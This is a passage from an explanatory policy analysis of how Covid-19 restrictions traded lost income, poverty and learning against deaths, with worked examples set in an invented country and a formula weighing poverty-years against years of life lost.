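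## Economic harm, and whether it trades off against deaths

Fear of crowded hospitals led governments to impose restrictions, and lost income was one of the main arguments for lifting them. In the invented country, a government that minimised lost income would choose light restrictions over strict ones, saving 5% of national income and accepting 25,000 more deaths. That choice makes sense only if national income is a good measure of economic harm and saving those lives costs that much.

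### What national income leaves out

Governments usually measure national income by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. GDP does not show who bears a loss. The moderate policy costs the invented country $24 billion, which could mean that all 10 million people lose $2,400 each, or that 600,000 people lose their entire $40,000 income and everyone else loses nothing.

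GDP also excludes transfers, because the government gets no production in return for them. Britain's furlough scheme paid 80% of the wages of people whose employers had no work for them, up to £2,500 a month. British GDP fell by about 10% in 2020, but furlough kept millions of households close to their normal income. In the United States GDP fell by 2% to 3% that year, while disposable income rose by about 6% after inflation, because Congress sent out cheques and raised unemployment benefits. The fall in GDP therefore overstated households' immediate loss of income, though governments borrowed the money and later taxpayers will bear part of the loss.

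Poor countries could provide much less economic support. According to the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *Social and Economic Impact of COVID-19* (2021), governments provided nearly $16 trillion of support in 2020, around 15% of world GDP, but a country's share depended on whether it could borrow and get money to people quickly. The same fall in GDP did more harm where the government could do neither.

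Lost schooling hardly appears in GDP. Many statistical offices value teaching at what it costs, so a closed school counts as producing as much as an open one if its teachers are still paid. Britain's office instead reduced its estimate of education output when pupils stopped attending, which made the country's fall in GDP look worse than its neighbours'. Neither method measures what children failed to learn. Development Asia's *From Crisis to Confidence* estimates that school closures in Asia and the Pacific averaged 41 weeks and that each child lost 0.8 of a learning-adjusted year as a result, which is a year of schooling weighted by how much pupils learn in it. Developing Asia's GDP fell by less than 1% in 2020. Any further effect on GDP will come when those children are working.

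Deaths can even raise income per head. Suppose none of the 30,000 people who die under the invented country's light policy had a job. National income is still $384 billion, but fewer people share it, so income per head is over $100 higher than if the 30,000 had lived.

GDP figures also arrive late and can be heavily revised. *Macroeconomic policies and OECD policy advice during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2026) found that real-time data and projections persistently underestimated GDP during the recovery. In 2023 Britain's statistical office revised its estimate of the economy's size at the end of 2021 from 1.2% below its pre-pandemic level to 0.6% above it. Lost output still matters, because output eventually pays for hospitals and furlough, but GDP is a poor guide to how much people are suffering in a given month.

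### Fear and orders

GDP fell in most countries in 2020, but it is hard to work out how much of the loss restrictions caused. Within the same few weeks, governments imposed restrictions, people stayed at home because they were afraid of the virus, and exporters lost customers abroad whatever their own government did.

*Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2021) addresses this attribution problem by using phone location records to count customers' visits to more than two million American businesses. It compares businesses in the same commuting zone (an area within which most people both live and work) but on different sides of a state or county border, where one side had a stay-at-home order and the other did not. Customers on both sides had much the same outbreak and the same news, so any difference in visits should be due to the order.

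Visits to businesses fell by 60 percentage points, and the orders explained only 7 of those points. Fear seems to explain much of the rest. Visits began falling before the orders came in, and they fell further in counties that had reported more Covid deaths. The orders had a larger effect on where people shopped, moving customers from businesses that officials considered non-essential to essential ones.

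The estimate may be too low for lockdowns in general. An order on one side of a border can alarm people on the other side, in which case the comparison misses part of its effect. American orders were also much looser than those in Italy or Spain, where the police fined people for being outdoors without a good reason.

Evidence from elsewhere also suggests that much of the economic damage would have happened without lockdowns. Sheridan and colleagues found that spending by one large bank's customers fell by about 29% in Denmark and 25% in Sweden, which had much lighter restrictions. Aum, Lee and Shin studied South Korea, where one region had a large outbreak but the government never ordered a lockdown. Employment still fell, and by comparing the fall with job losses in Britain and the United States, they concluded that lockdowns caused at most half of the losses in those two countries. In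 the first wave, orders therefore probably caused between an eighth and a half of the economic damage in rich countries.

A stay-at-home order that barely changes what people do causes little economic harm, which is often presented as a defence of lockdowns, but it cannot prevent many infections either. *The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic and Policy Responses on Excess Mortality* (Agrawal, Cantor and colleagues, 2021) tracked excess deaths before and after stay-at-home orders in 43 countries and every American state, and found no fall after the orders. Across countries, each week's delay in issuing an order was associated with 9 more excess deaths per 100,000 people, but the uncertainty interval just included zero. There was no such pattern among American states.

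Governments tend to order lockdowns when they expect deaths to rise, which would make the orders look useless or even harmful. Agrawal and colleagues checked for this and found that, before the orders, excess deaths had not been rising faster in the places that locked down than elsewhere. The check is only partly reassuring, because ministers who see infections climbing can expect deaths that are not yet in the figures. Agrawal and colleagues stress that the orders seemed to add little to what people were already doing, which does not show that distancing fails.

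### Elimination and mitigation

If people's own fear causes most of the economic damage, a government might protect the economy best by eliminating the virus. Oliu-Barton and colleagues argued this in *The Lancet* in 2021. They divided the 37 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), most of them rich countries, into two groups. Five countries (Australia, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea) sought elimination, trying to stop community spread as fast as possible. The other 32 sought mitigation, tightening restrictions step by step to keep hospitals from being overwhelmed.

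Over the first twelve months, Covid deaths per head were about 25 times lower in the five countries that pursued elimination than in the other group. The elimination group's GDP had also returned to pre-pandemic levels by early 2021, while the other group's had not. The elimination group had restricted people's liberties less, too.

The mechanism is plausible, because holding infections steady at a low level takes no larger cut in contacts than holding them steady at a high level. With no infections, a country can drop most domestic restrictions, and people have little to fear from going to a restaurant. The remaining economic costs come from border controls and a short lockdown whenever the virus gets in.

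However, the comparison does not show that the other 32 countries could have done the same. Four of the five are islands, and South Korea's only land border is closed. Germany has nine neighbours and relies on workers who cross the border every day. Agrawal and colleagues found little variation in how well stay-at-home orders worked, except that they seemed more effective in island nations and Hawaii.

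Japan also fits badly in the elimination group. Its government never set out to eliminate the virus and had no legal power to confine people to their homes. Including it comes close to sorting countries by their results. The countries in the group also have capable governments that people mostly obey, which would help under any strategy.

Elimination also does not protect a country's economy from what happens abroad. Iceland's GDP fell by about 7% in 2020 because tourists stopped coming. *Avoiding Trillion Dollar Delays*, from the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, found that economic losses were largest in countries with long lockdowns, heavy reliance on trade or tourism, or poor early access to vaccines and tests. The comparison also ended before the Delta and Omicron variants, which made elimination much harder to sustain. Australia and New Zealand gave it up in late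 2021, after most of their adults had received a vaccine.

Even so, rich countries with few deaths in 2020 did not generally lose more output than those with many. Norway, Denmark and Finland kept deaths low without being islands, and their GDP fell by 1% to 3%. Sweden's fell by a similar amount, although it closed much less and had far more deaths that year. Britain and Spain had both high deaths and falls in GDP of around 10%. Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues found that countries in Europe and Central Asia that imposed restrictions earlier had lower peak mortality and better economic results. These patterns are hard to reconcile with a steep trade-off, though the countries that acted early may also have been better governed.

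Baker (2026), an epidemiologist who argued for elimination in 2020, wants New Zealand to keep the capacity to exclude or eliminate a virus, for use only in the most severe pandemics. That restriction seems right, because closing a border costs roughly the same whatever the disease, while the benefit grows with how deadly it is.

### American states

Comparing American states removes some of these differences, since they share a currency, a central bank and federal relief programmes. In *Assessing COVID-19 pandemic policies and behaviours and their economic and educational trade-offs*, Bollyky, Castro and colleagues (2023) compared all 50 states and Washington, DC, from January 2020 to July 2022. They adjusted death rates for age and common illnesses, and infection rates for population density, then looked for links with policies, GDP, employment and school test scores.

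Adjusted death rates varied about fourfold between US states, from 147 per 100,000 people in Hawaii to 581 in Arizona. States that used more mandates had fewer infections, and states with higher vaccination rates had fewer deaths. States with less poverty, more education and more people who said they trusted others also did better.

| Outcome | What the comparison of states found |
|---|---|
| GDP | No link with policies, infections or deaths |
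| Employment | Lower where restaurants closed; higher where there were more infections and deaths |
| Reading scores | No link with policies, infections or deaths |
| Fourth-grade mathematics scores | Lower in states with several of the mandates, but no link with school closures |

The GDP result is reassuring, but it is weak evidence. A comparison of only 51 places could easily miss a real effect, especially as a state's GDP depends so much on its industries. Hawaii had the lowest adjusted death rate but also one of the largest falls in output in 2020, mainly because its economy relies on tourism. Federal money also went to every state, which reduced the effect that a state's own restrictions had on local spending.

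The employment result is the study's best evidence for a trade-off. An employment rate one percentage point higher was associated with 1,574 more infections per 10,000 people, or nearly one person in six. The estimate is very imprecise, with an uncertainty interval from 884 to 7,107. The relationship also cannot be wholly causal in any simple way, because it implies at least 15 infections for each extra person in work. States with more people in work were probably more open in other respects too. Still, restaurant closures very likely reduced employment, and this effect may be clearer in employment than in GDP because restaurants employ many people relative to the value of what they sell.

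Most other American research covers a much shorter period. *Understanding macroeconomic indicators affected by COVID-19 containment policies in the United States* (Cho, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reviews 42 studies, selected from 4,516 records, that measured economic outcomes alongside restrictions. Of these, 38 covered stay-at-home orders and 37 workplace closures. The most common outcomes were jobs (16 studies) and consumer spending (10). Only nine measured broad indicators such as GDP, inflation or public deficits. Thirteen used stand-ins for economic activity, such as traffic or electricity use.

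The review lists these indicators but does not combine the results into one estimate of what restrictions cost. According to the review, the studies mostly show associations, not causes. Thirty-five of the 42 used no data from after 2020, so they provide little evidence on whether a state that closed early in the pandemic recovered sooner. That matters for any trade-off, because the economic case for restrictions is that a loss now prevents a bigger one later.

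### Eat Out to Help Out

In August 2020 the British government tried to raise spending directly through Eat Out to Help Out, which paid half the price of food and soft drinks, up to £10 a person, in participating restaurants from Monday to Wednesday. Medical News Today's *Did Eat Out to Help Out increase COVID-19 cases in England* reports that the scheme subsidised 160 million meals at a cost of £849 million, or about £5.30 each. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, later told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that ministers had not consulted scientists before announcing the scheme.

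Fetzer (2021), in *Subsidising the spread of COVID-19*, found that areas where more people used the UK's Eat Out to Help Out restaurant discount had more new infection clusters within a week of the scheme's start, and a slowdown in infections after it ended. But those areas might have differed in other ways, so Fetzer also used the weather, since rain at lunch or dinner time keeps some people away from restaurants. Areas with heavy rain at mealtimes on discount days had fewer infections, while rain on other days or at other hours made no detectable difference. If rain had reduced infections just by keeping people at home, it should have done so on those other days as well.

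His working paper, *Subsidizing the spread of COVID19* (2020), attributed 8% to 17% of new local infection clusters in the period to the scheme. The published version put the share at around 11%, according to Medical Xpress' *Stimulus designed to help restaurant* (2021).

The University of Warwick, Fetzer's university, announced that the scheme had driven infections up by 8% to 17%. Full Fact said this was not quite right because he had counted clusters, not people, and added that the size of the effect is hard to estimate. The Treasury rejected the findings, noting that infections had also risen in European countries without such a scheme. Those increases abroad do not refute a comparison between areas within Britain, but they are a fair reason to doubt that the scheme caused the second wave.

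A rough calculation supports that doubt. If the scheme caused 11% of infections as well as 11% of clusters, it raised the total by about 12%. An epidemic that doubles every ten days grows by 12% in less than two days, so the scheme would have brought the autumn wave forward by about that long. Infections were low in August, so a 12% increase did limited damage.

The economic benefit was also limited. *The economic impacts of the UK's Eat Out to Help Out scheme* (Gonzalez Pampillon, Nunez Chaim and Overman, 2024) compared areas with more and fewer participating restaurants. It found that the scheme increased visits and recruitment while it lasted, but people did not keep eating out more after the discount ended. Fetzer also found that restaurant visits declined as the scheme ended.

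The case shows what can go wrong when a policy targets spending in a pandemic. Restaurant spending was a proxy for the survival of restaurants and their jobs, which the government could have supported directly by extending furlough or paying firms' rent. Instead, it chose support that worked only if people made more contacts, including indoors. Defenders can reasonably reply that August was the safest month of the year to do this, and that the government also wanted to reassure people who were still afraid to go out.

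### Joining the two kinds of model

Before 2020, economists had paid little attention to lockdowns and rarely worked with health scientists (*Pandonomics*). Pearson (2025), an OECD director, calls health and economics in that period "two different worlds of evidence" in the presentation *Evidence Gaps (Continue to) Undermine Resilience to Health Shocks*. Governments therefore received forecasts of deaths from one set of models and of lost output from another.

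Models of the epidemic and models of the economy each tended to leave out the other's subject. The simulation by Ferguson and colleagues that predicted 510,000 British deaths assumed that nobody would change their behaviour without restrictions. *Containment efforts hurting economies, OECD says, but alternative is worse* (Langton, 2020) reported an OECD estimate that each month of containment would cost two percentage points of annual GDP. The OECD thought that doing nothing would be worse, but that estimate compares containment with a normal year, which was not an option for any government.

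Suppose an epidemic model that ignores voluntary caution predicts that the invented country would have 45,000 deaths without restrictions. The strict policy leads to 5,000 deaths, so the modellers credit it with preventing 40,000. The economists compare it with a normal year and attribute the full $36 billion loss to it. The realistic alternative is the light policy, under which many people stay at home anyway, 30,000 die and the country loses $16 billion.

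| Invented baselines for judging the strict policy | Deaths prevented | Income lost | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic model for deaths, normal year for income | 40,000 | $36 billion | $0.9 million |
| Light policy for both | 25,000 | $20 billion | $0.8 million |
| Epidemic model for deaths, light policy for income | 40,000 | $20 billion | $0.5 million |
| Light policy for deaths, normal year for income | 25,000 | $36 billion | $1.4 million |

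Using both wrong baselines exaggerates the benefits and the costs, and here the two errors happen to nearly cancel in the last column. Using one right baseline and one wrong one distorts the result more. The correct figure is $0.8 million, but one mixture makes the strict policy look almost twice as expensive and the other makes it look more than a third cheaper. Supporters and opponents of restrictions can therefore each choose the mixture that favours their position.

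Separate models also miss feedback over time. When restrictions end, infections may rise again and customers may stay away, or the government may have to close everything a second time. An economic model with no virus in it leaves out these effects and predicts a quick recovery.

Integrated models calculate infections and output together. Doohan (2023) describes one called Daedalus, which divides a country's population by age and by the sector people work in. Closing a sector prevents contacts among its workers and customers but also stops its output, and sickness among workers reduces output too. The model adds the value of lost life-years and school-years to the fall in GDP. Integrated models can produce results that separate models of infections and output would not, including one in which moderate lockdowns cost the most. They still need an assumption about how strongly people react to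 danger, and the range from an eighth to a half shows how uncertain that is.

### Acting early

The OECD's *The Economic Case for Pandemic Preparedness and Response* (September 2026) is the most recent large study of this kind. It combined epidemic and economic models for 51 countries and tested eight measures against five hypothetical outbreaks in the months before vaccines are available. It found mainly that adopting hand hygiene, masks and physical distancing early saves more lives and disrupts the economy less than acting late, which may make lockdowns necessary.

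El Español's *Confiar únicamente en los confinamientos durante un brote pandémico provocaría caídas* (2026) reports that relying on lockdowns alone would cut GDP by up to 29% in the OECD's models, while simple measures could reduce deaths by 40%. Pearson had earlier presented results for a coronavirus-like outbreak under the heading "Lockdowns are the most expensive way to save lives". He compared lockdowns alone with handwashing, masks and ventilation, either on their own or combined with lockdowns or with home working and travel limits.

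Exponential growth explains much of the advantage of acting early. Suppose infections double every 3.5 days before a lockdown and halve every 14 days during one. A government that waits one more week starts its lockdown with four times as many infections. It gains a week of normal trade but then needs four extra weeks of lockdown to bring infections back down to where they were before the delay, and more people die.

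The OECD's figures for doing nothing assume that nobody takes countermeasures and nobody is immune. Monsivais Preciado (2026), in *La OCDE insta a invertir en prevenir pandemias*, reports a loss of up to 16.2% of GDP in a measles-like outbreak. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *OECD* (2026) reports that an influenza-like outbreak could kill 5% of the population within nine months. Michael Müller, an OECD analyst, conceded that the assumptions are unrealistic and described the scenario as a stress test. People would take precautions on their own, as Americans did before their stay-at-home orders.

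The figures also show why GDP would be a bad sole target. The 16.2% and the 29% are both upper limits and may come from different outbreaks. But if they applied to the same one, a government with only those two options that cared only about GDP would do nothing. In a country of 10 million, 5% of the population is 500,000 people.

A government that responds early to every worrying outbreak will sometimes restrict people because of a virus that would have died out anyway. The risk of such false alarms is a strong argument against early lockdowns but a weak one against early masks and ventilation, which cause little harm or expense if they prove unnecessary. The OECD estimates that its members could prepare adequately for just under $6 per person a year, most of it for stocks of protective equipment and hygiene supplies.

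How far simple measures can replace lockdowns depends on how contagious the virus is. If its R0 is 2.5, a government has to prevent more than 60% of transmission to make infections fall, and masks, ventilation, testing and people's own caution might together come close. Measles has an R0 of at least 12 in a population without immunity, so the government would have to prevent more than nine in ten infections, which masks and handwashing are unlikely to achieve.

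## Poverty against mortality

National income shows how much a country loses in a pandemic, but not how many people lose enough to become poor. Decerf, Ferreira and colleagues (2021), in *Lives and livelihoods*, proposed counting the economic harm in poverty-years and the deaths in years of life lost. Both are years of human life, so nobody has to put a price on a death. The only other thing needed is a rate of exchange:

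welfare loss = αL + P,

where L is the number of years of life lost, P is the number of added poverty-years, and α (alpha) is the number of poverty-years that are as bad as one lost year of life.

### What the formula assumes

In this method a person is dead, poor or not poor in any given year, and nothing else about the year matters. If a year out of poverty is worth 1, a year in poverty p and a year of being dead 0, then death costs 1 for each year lost and poverty costs 1 − p. It follows that

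α = 1/(1 − p).

Someone who thinks a year in poverty is worth 95% of a year out of it has an α of 20. At 80%, α is 5, and at 50%, it is 2. It falls below 1 only if poverty is worse than death.

The formula adds these losses across people and years without adjustment. A year of life lost now counts the same as one lost in thirty years, and ten people who are poor for one year count as much as one person who is poor for ten. Income matters only when it crosses the poverty line, so the formula records no loss when a comfortable family falls to just above the line, or when a family already below it can no longer buy enough food. It also leaves out illness among survivors, loneliness and lost schooling. But it gives a lost year the same weight in every country, whereas valuations in money usually give less weight to deaths in poor countries, because people there have less to spend on their own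 safety.

In the invented country, the light policy causes a loss of 300,000α + 200,000, the moderate one 180,000α + 350,000 and the strict one 50,000α + 750,000. Moving from light to moderate restrictions saves 120,000 years of life but adds 150,000 poverty-years, which is worthwhile if α is above 1.25. Moving from moderate to strict saves another 130,000 years of life but adds 400,000 poverty-years, which is worthwhile if α is above about 3.1. So the light policy is best if α is below 1.25, the moderate one if it is between 1.25 and about 3.1, and the strict one if it is higher.

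### 145 countries in 2020

*Death and Destitution* (Ferreira, Sterck and colleagues, 2021) applied the formula to 145 countries with 96% of the world's population, for the year to 15 December 2020. It calculated years of life lost from reported Covid deaths. Most countries had not published these deaths by age, so it assumed that people of all ages were equally likely to catch the virus, and used French fatality rates for rich countries and Chinese rates for the rest. The total was 19.3 million years.

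Their poverty figures are forecasts, because no country had household income data for 2020 yet. They took each country's 2019 income distribution and raised or lowered all incomes by the growth that the World Bank had forecast in January 2020, before a pandemic was expected. They repeated this with the Bank's October forecast and compared the number of poor people. They assumed that inequality did not change and that the extra poverty lasted only a year. At the extreme poverty line of $1.90 a day, the pandemic added 121 million poverty-years, 74.2 million of them in India. With higher lines for richer countries, rising to $21.70 a day for the richest, it added 300 million.

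Dividing a country's poverty-years by its lost years of life gives the α at which the two losses are equal. With the higher poverty lines, the median ratio was 15.7, and ratios ranged from 0.33 in Bosnia and Herzegovina to 5,537 in Burundi. Poverty was the larger loss in 108 countries at an α of 5, and still in 70, most of them poor, at an α of 20. Burundi's figure mainly reflects bad records, since its reported deaths amounted to only 14 lost years of life.

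Whether rich or poor countries suffered more depended on both α and the poverty line. At $1.90 a day, poor countries added an average of 2,568 poverty-years per 100,000 people and rich countries added 28.5, but rich countries lost far more years of life. If, for example, a poor country lost 10 years of life per 100,000 people and a rich one lost 300, their total losses with an α of 5 would be about 2,600 and 1,500. With an α of 20, they would be about 2,800 and 6,000. Ferreira and colleagues found the same reversal in the real data. With the higher poverty lines, poverty-years no longer fell with national income, and richer countries had larger total losses on average at either value of α.

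### How many poverty-years is a year of life worth?

Ferreira and colleagues thought an α between 5 and 20 was plausible, but they had no good evidence for that range. Their own early surveys in Britain, the United States and South Africa gave an average of only 2.6. In *Lives, Livelihoods, and Learning*, Decerf, Friedman and colleagues (2024) calculated α from a standard economic assumption about how quickly extra income becomes less valuable as people get richer. They got an average of 4, with country values from about 1 to 10.

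The best direct evidence comes from a survey of 20,000 people in Colombia, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2025), in *For Shorter or Poorer*, asked people to imagine a painless disease that would kill them in D years. A drug would give them N more years, but they and their households would live in poverty for the rest of their lives. In the simplest case, somebody who takes the drug prefers D + N poor years to D years out of poverty, which implies

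α > (D + N)/N.

If someone with 10 years left would take the drug to gain 10 more, that implies an α above 2. If they would take it to gain only 5, that implies an α above 3. By varying D and N, the researchers could estimate how α was distributed across the population.

Most people valued extra years in poverty very little. The share with no interest in the drug was 8% when it was free and 53% when it would make them poor. The estimates of α were between 1 and 2, and the benchmark was 1.33. Nigeria, the poorest of the seven countries, had the highest values, at roughly 1.6 to 2. Results were similar when the drug took half the household's income, and when respondents were asked which life other people would choose. About two thirds of respondents thought that people in their country would rather live to 50 free from poverty than to 75 in it.

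An α of 1.33 implies that a year in poverty is worth only a quarter as much as a year out of it. Governments that took this literally would give much less weight to saving poor people than to saving anyone else. The formula avoids this by giving every lost year the same weight, which is inconsistent with the reasoning behind the survey. Most of the respondents were not poor, and they may have misjudged poverty as healthy people misjudge illness. Showing some of them photographs of poor households did not change their answers, but this only partly eases the concern.

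The survey also asked about permanent poverty, while the pandemic made many people poor for a year or two, and a year of poverty is easier to bear when one expects to recover. Some respondents may also have refused the drug to spare the rest of their household, weighing one person's extra years against several people's poverty, which would make the estimated α too low. This effect is probably small, because each additional household member lowered the share of people who took the drug by less than one percentage point. Allowing for all this, an α of perhaps 2 to 4 seems more reasonable for a pandemic than either the benchmark or the original range.

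| α | Basis for the value | Light (invented) | Moderate (invented) | Strict (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Poverty as bad as death | **500** | 530 | 800 |
| 1.33 | Benchmark from the survey of 20,000 | 600 | **590** | 820 |
| 2.6 | Early surveys | 980 | **820** | 880 |
| 4 | Calculated average | 1,400 | 1,070 | **950** |
| 5 | Bottom of the original range | 1,700 | 1,250 | **1,000** |
| 20 | Top of the original range | 6,200 | 3,950 | **1,750** |

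The last three columns give the invented country's welfare loss in thousands of poverty-years, with the smallest loss in bold. Strict restrictions have the smallest loss throughout the original range. With the survey values, moderate restrictions do best, though at 1.33 the light policy is almost as good. With a range of 2 to 4, either moderate or strict restrictions could be best.

### Correcting the deaths

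The 145-country study used reported deaths, a choice that matters most where governments missed most deaths. India reported about 149,000 Covid deaths for 2020, but a later estimate based on a household survey was 1.19 million excess deaths. Ferreira and colleagues' world totals imply about 12 lost years per death. If that also held in India, its reported deaths would mean 1.8 million lost years, with about 41 poverty-years for each. Using excess deaths raises the loss to 14.3 million years and lowers the ratio to about 5. Excess deaths can include people who died because they became poor, so some harm may appear on both sides of the ratio. Even so, the answer for India depends on α when excess deaths are used, whereas poverty dominates at any proposed α when only reported deaths are counted.

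The 2024 study repeated the comparison for 2020 and 2021, using the World Health Organization's excess deaths and newer poverty estimates, and found that the average person worldwide had lost 19 days of life. That was too high, because it implies about 27 lost years for each of the 14.9 million excess deaths in a pandemic that mostly killed older people. *Reproducibility package for Lives, Livelihoods, And Learning* (Friedman, Yonzan and colleagues, 2026), which accompanies the journal version, gives 8 days, or about 11 years per death. The average person also spent 17 more days in poverty, so the two losses are equal at an α of about 2.

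Decerf and colleagues, who ran the survey of 20,000 people, break down the same data by income group. Their poverty line rises with a country's typical income.

| Country group | Added poverty-years per 100 people | Years of life lost per 100 people | α at which the losses are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income | 5.3 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| Lower-middle-income | 9.4 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Upper-middle-income | 1.6 | 1.8 | Below 1 |
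| High-income | −1.2 | 2.1 | None, because poverty fell |

Poverty fell in the richest group of countries because of government support such as the American relief payments. In the two poorer groups, better death data greatly weaken the claim that poverty was a larger loss than deaths, but the low α from the survey largely restores it. With an α of 2 to 4, poverty was clearly the larger loss in low-income countries and probably also in lower-middle-income countries.

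Friedman and colleagues also project that school closures will cause an average of 31 more days in poverty per person, because pupils who learned less will earn less. Including those days raises the break-even α to about 6 worldwide. But the projection runs to 2100 and depends heavily on how much pupils catch up.

### Correcting the poverty

Later estimates of the increase in extreme poverty in 2020 are mostly lower than 121 million. *How many people is the COVID-19 pandemic pushing into poverty?* (Moyer, Verhagen and colleagues, 2022) estimated an increase of 73.9 million compared with a world without Covid, with scenarios ranging from 43.5 to 155 million. *Rural household vulnerability and COVID-19* cites an estimate by Mahler and colleagues of about 90 million. The World Bank estimated in 2022 that the number of people in extreme poverty had risen by about 70 million since 2019, which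 is consistent with the 90 million because poverty would otherwise have kept falling.

India accounts for much of the uncertainty, because it had no official household spending survey after 2011–12 until one covered 2022–23. Using the new survey, the World Bank put extreme poverty at 2.3% of Indians, or about 33 million people. Part of the fall in measured poverty came from a change in how the survey asked about spending, and many people who became poor in 2020 may have recovered by 2022–23. Still, the estimate of 74 million extra poor people in 2020 now looks high. If it was too high by the same proportion as the world total, India's ratio drops from about 5 to about 4.

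The forecasts rely on GDP, which is a weak guide to incomes where many people farm for themselves or work without contracts. Household surveys are better evidence of hardship. *Falling living standards during the COVID-19 crisis* (Egger, Miguel and colleagues, 2021) combined 16 surveys of more than 30,000 people in Bangladesh, Burkina Faso, Colombia, Ghana, Kenya, Nepal, the Philippines, Rwanda and Sierra Leone. The share of households that reported a fall in income ranged from 8% to 87%, with a median of 68%. Many families were eating less three months into the crisis, and neither savings nor government aid made up for the losses. These surveys measure falling incomes, so they cannot confirm how many people fell below a poverty line.

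The people with the least protection often lost work first. *Unintended Consequences of COVID-19 Public Health and Social Measures in Camps*, by Hintermeier, Bozorgmehr and colleagues, reviewed 35 studies of refugees and other displaced people. In Mali, for example, distancing rules kept displaced people from going out to look for work.

All these figures measure losses from the whole pandemic, and restrictions caused only part of them. In rich countries, government orders probably caused between an eighth and a half of the early damage. Laborde, Martin and Vos (2021), in *Impacts of COVID‐19 on global poverty, food security, and diets*, attribute most of the fall in world output to lockdown measures, but their result comes from a simulation rather than a comparison of places with and without orders. Poor countries also lost exports, tourism and money sent home by migrants, whatever their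 own governments did.

For the same reason, the ratio of poverty-years to lost years of life cannot show whether a policy was right. Australia, China, Japan and Vietnam all had ratios above 20, largely because few people died there. In the invented country, the strict policy leads to 750,000 poverty-years and 50,000 lost years of life, a ratio of 15. At an α of 5, the strict policy is still the best of the three, although poverty is the larger loss and might be blamed on the restrictions. The relevant comparison is between the poverty a restriction adds and the years of life it saves.

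### Did lockdowns suit poor countries?

In spring 2020 many low-income countries adopted restrictions much like Europe's. Zachary Barnett-Howell and Mushfiq Mobarak, economists at Yale, argued that the benefits would be far smaller in those countries. They combined an epidemic model with estimates of what people in each country would pay to avoid a risk of death, and valued suppressing the virus at 59% of a year's GDP in the United States but only 14% in Bangladesh. Poor countries have fewer old people to protect, and slowing infections saves fewer lives where most patients could never get a ventilator. In the invented example of flattening the curve, about two thirds of the lives saved depended on intensive care. People who live on each day's earnings are also less able to stay at home.

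Alex Broadbent, a philosopher then at the University of Johannesburg, made a similar case about Africa, where half the population is under 20. He thought lockdown would be unworkable in crowded settlements and that hunger could kill more people than lockdown saved. In *The Intergenerational Mortality Tradeoff of COVID-19 Lockdown Policies*, Ma, Shapira and colleagues (2021) modelled this danger using the historical link between recessions and child deaths. They estimated that a lockdown in some low-income countries could cause 1.76 child deaths for every Covid death it prevented, compared with 0.59 in lower-middle-income countries.

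Even at the lower figure of 0.59 child deaths for each Covid death prevented, about 35 years of life are lost for every 12 saved, if a young child who dies loses about 60 years and a Covid victim about 12.

There is little sign that child deaths rose so much. United Nations estimates show them continuing to fall worldwide in 2020 and 2021, although records are weakest in the places where children were most at risk. Decerf and colleagues, in the 2024 study, cite an estimate that disruption to health services may have raised child mortality by up to 3.5% in a group of poorer countries. A rise of that size would still mean many thousands of deaths, but the worst predictions about lockdowns now look too pessimistic.

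Early predictions about Covid-19 in poor countries were too optimistic. Levin and colleagues found in 2022 that an infection was about twice as likely to kill a person of a given age in a developing country as in a rich one. The demographic argument still holds, because the risk rises steeply with age, but it is weaker than it looked in April 2020. Decerf and colleagues found that in most countries, letting the virus spread until herd immunity would have caused a larger welfare loss than what actually happened. This supports acting against the virus, but it does not show that a lockdown was better than milder measures.

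*The Macroeconomics of Pandemics around the World* presents a model in which the age structure of poorer countries favours laxer policy. But people close to subsistence keep working even when they are infected or at risk of infection, so the virus spreads more than it would among people who can afford to be cautious. This strengthens the case for government action, but also makes a stay-at-home order harder to enforce unless the government pays people enough to comply.

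Early lockdowns in India and Peru did not prevent heavy losses. India locked down 1.3 billion people on 25 March 2020 with four hours' notice, when it had about 600 confirmed cases. The Centre for Monitoring Indian Economy, a private research firm, estimated that 122 million people had lost their work by April. Migrant workers walked hundreds of miles home. Infections rose as the lockdown eased and did not peak until September. Peru's lockdown was also strict, but many people had to keep working or shopping in crowded markets. At the $1.90 poverty line and an α of 5, Peru had the largest combined loss of all 145 countries. Vietnam, which closed its borders early and traced contacts aggressively, had one of the smallest.

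Governments can also close some sectors and leave others open. *Competing societal objectives in epidemic mitigation*, a 2025 study, models the Philippines over six months and finds the best set of closures for each of several objectives.

| Objective | Covid deaths | Person-months in poverty |
|---|---|---|
| Highest GDP | 14,300 | 150 million |
| Lowest poverty | 14,200 | 142 million |
| Highest welfare, ignoring poverty | 12,800 | 168 million |
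| Highest welfare, ignoring GDP | 12,700 | 155 million |

The plan that maximises GDP leads to more deaths and more poverty than the plan that minimises poverty, so GDP is a poor proxy even for the incomes of the poor. Compared with the lowest-poverty plan, the plan that ignores GDP prevents 1,500 deaths but adds 13 million person-months of poverty, or about 1.1 million poverty-years. At 12 years of life per death, that is 60 poverty-years for each year of life saved, three times the highest α that anyone in this debate has proposed, so the lowest-poverty plan is the better of the two. However, all the plans lead to fairly similar numbers of deaths, so the model is little help in choosing between controlling the epidemic and letting it spread.

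For low-income countries with young populations, few hospital beds and little money for support, the case against a long general lockdown seems strong. It is weaker for middle-income countries such as Peru, which had more old people and lost far more years of life. In both, the poverty a restriction causes depends on how much lost income the government replaces. Togo, one of the world's poorest countries, began sending about $20 a month to informal workers' mobile phones in April 2020. A payment like that lowers P without raising L, so it improves a policy whatever the value of α.

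## Mental health and schooling

Neither governments' daily figures nor the formula that weighs poverty against deaths counted people who became depressed or children who stopped learning. In spring 2020 a minister could see the previous day's deaths and hospital admissions, but mental health surveys took months, and many countries had cancelled school tests. Researchers have since produced a lot of evidence, but much of it, like the evidence on lost income, measures the effects of the whole pandemic and not of the restrictions alone.

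### A quarter more, or almost no change

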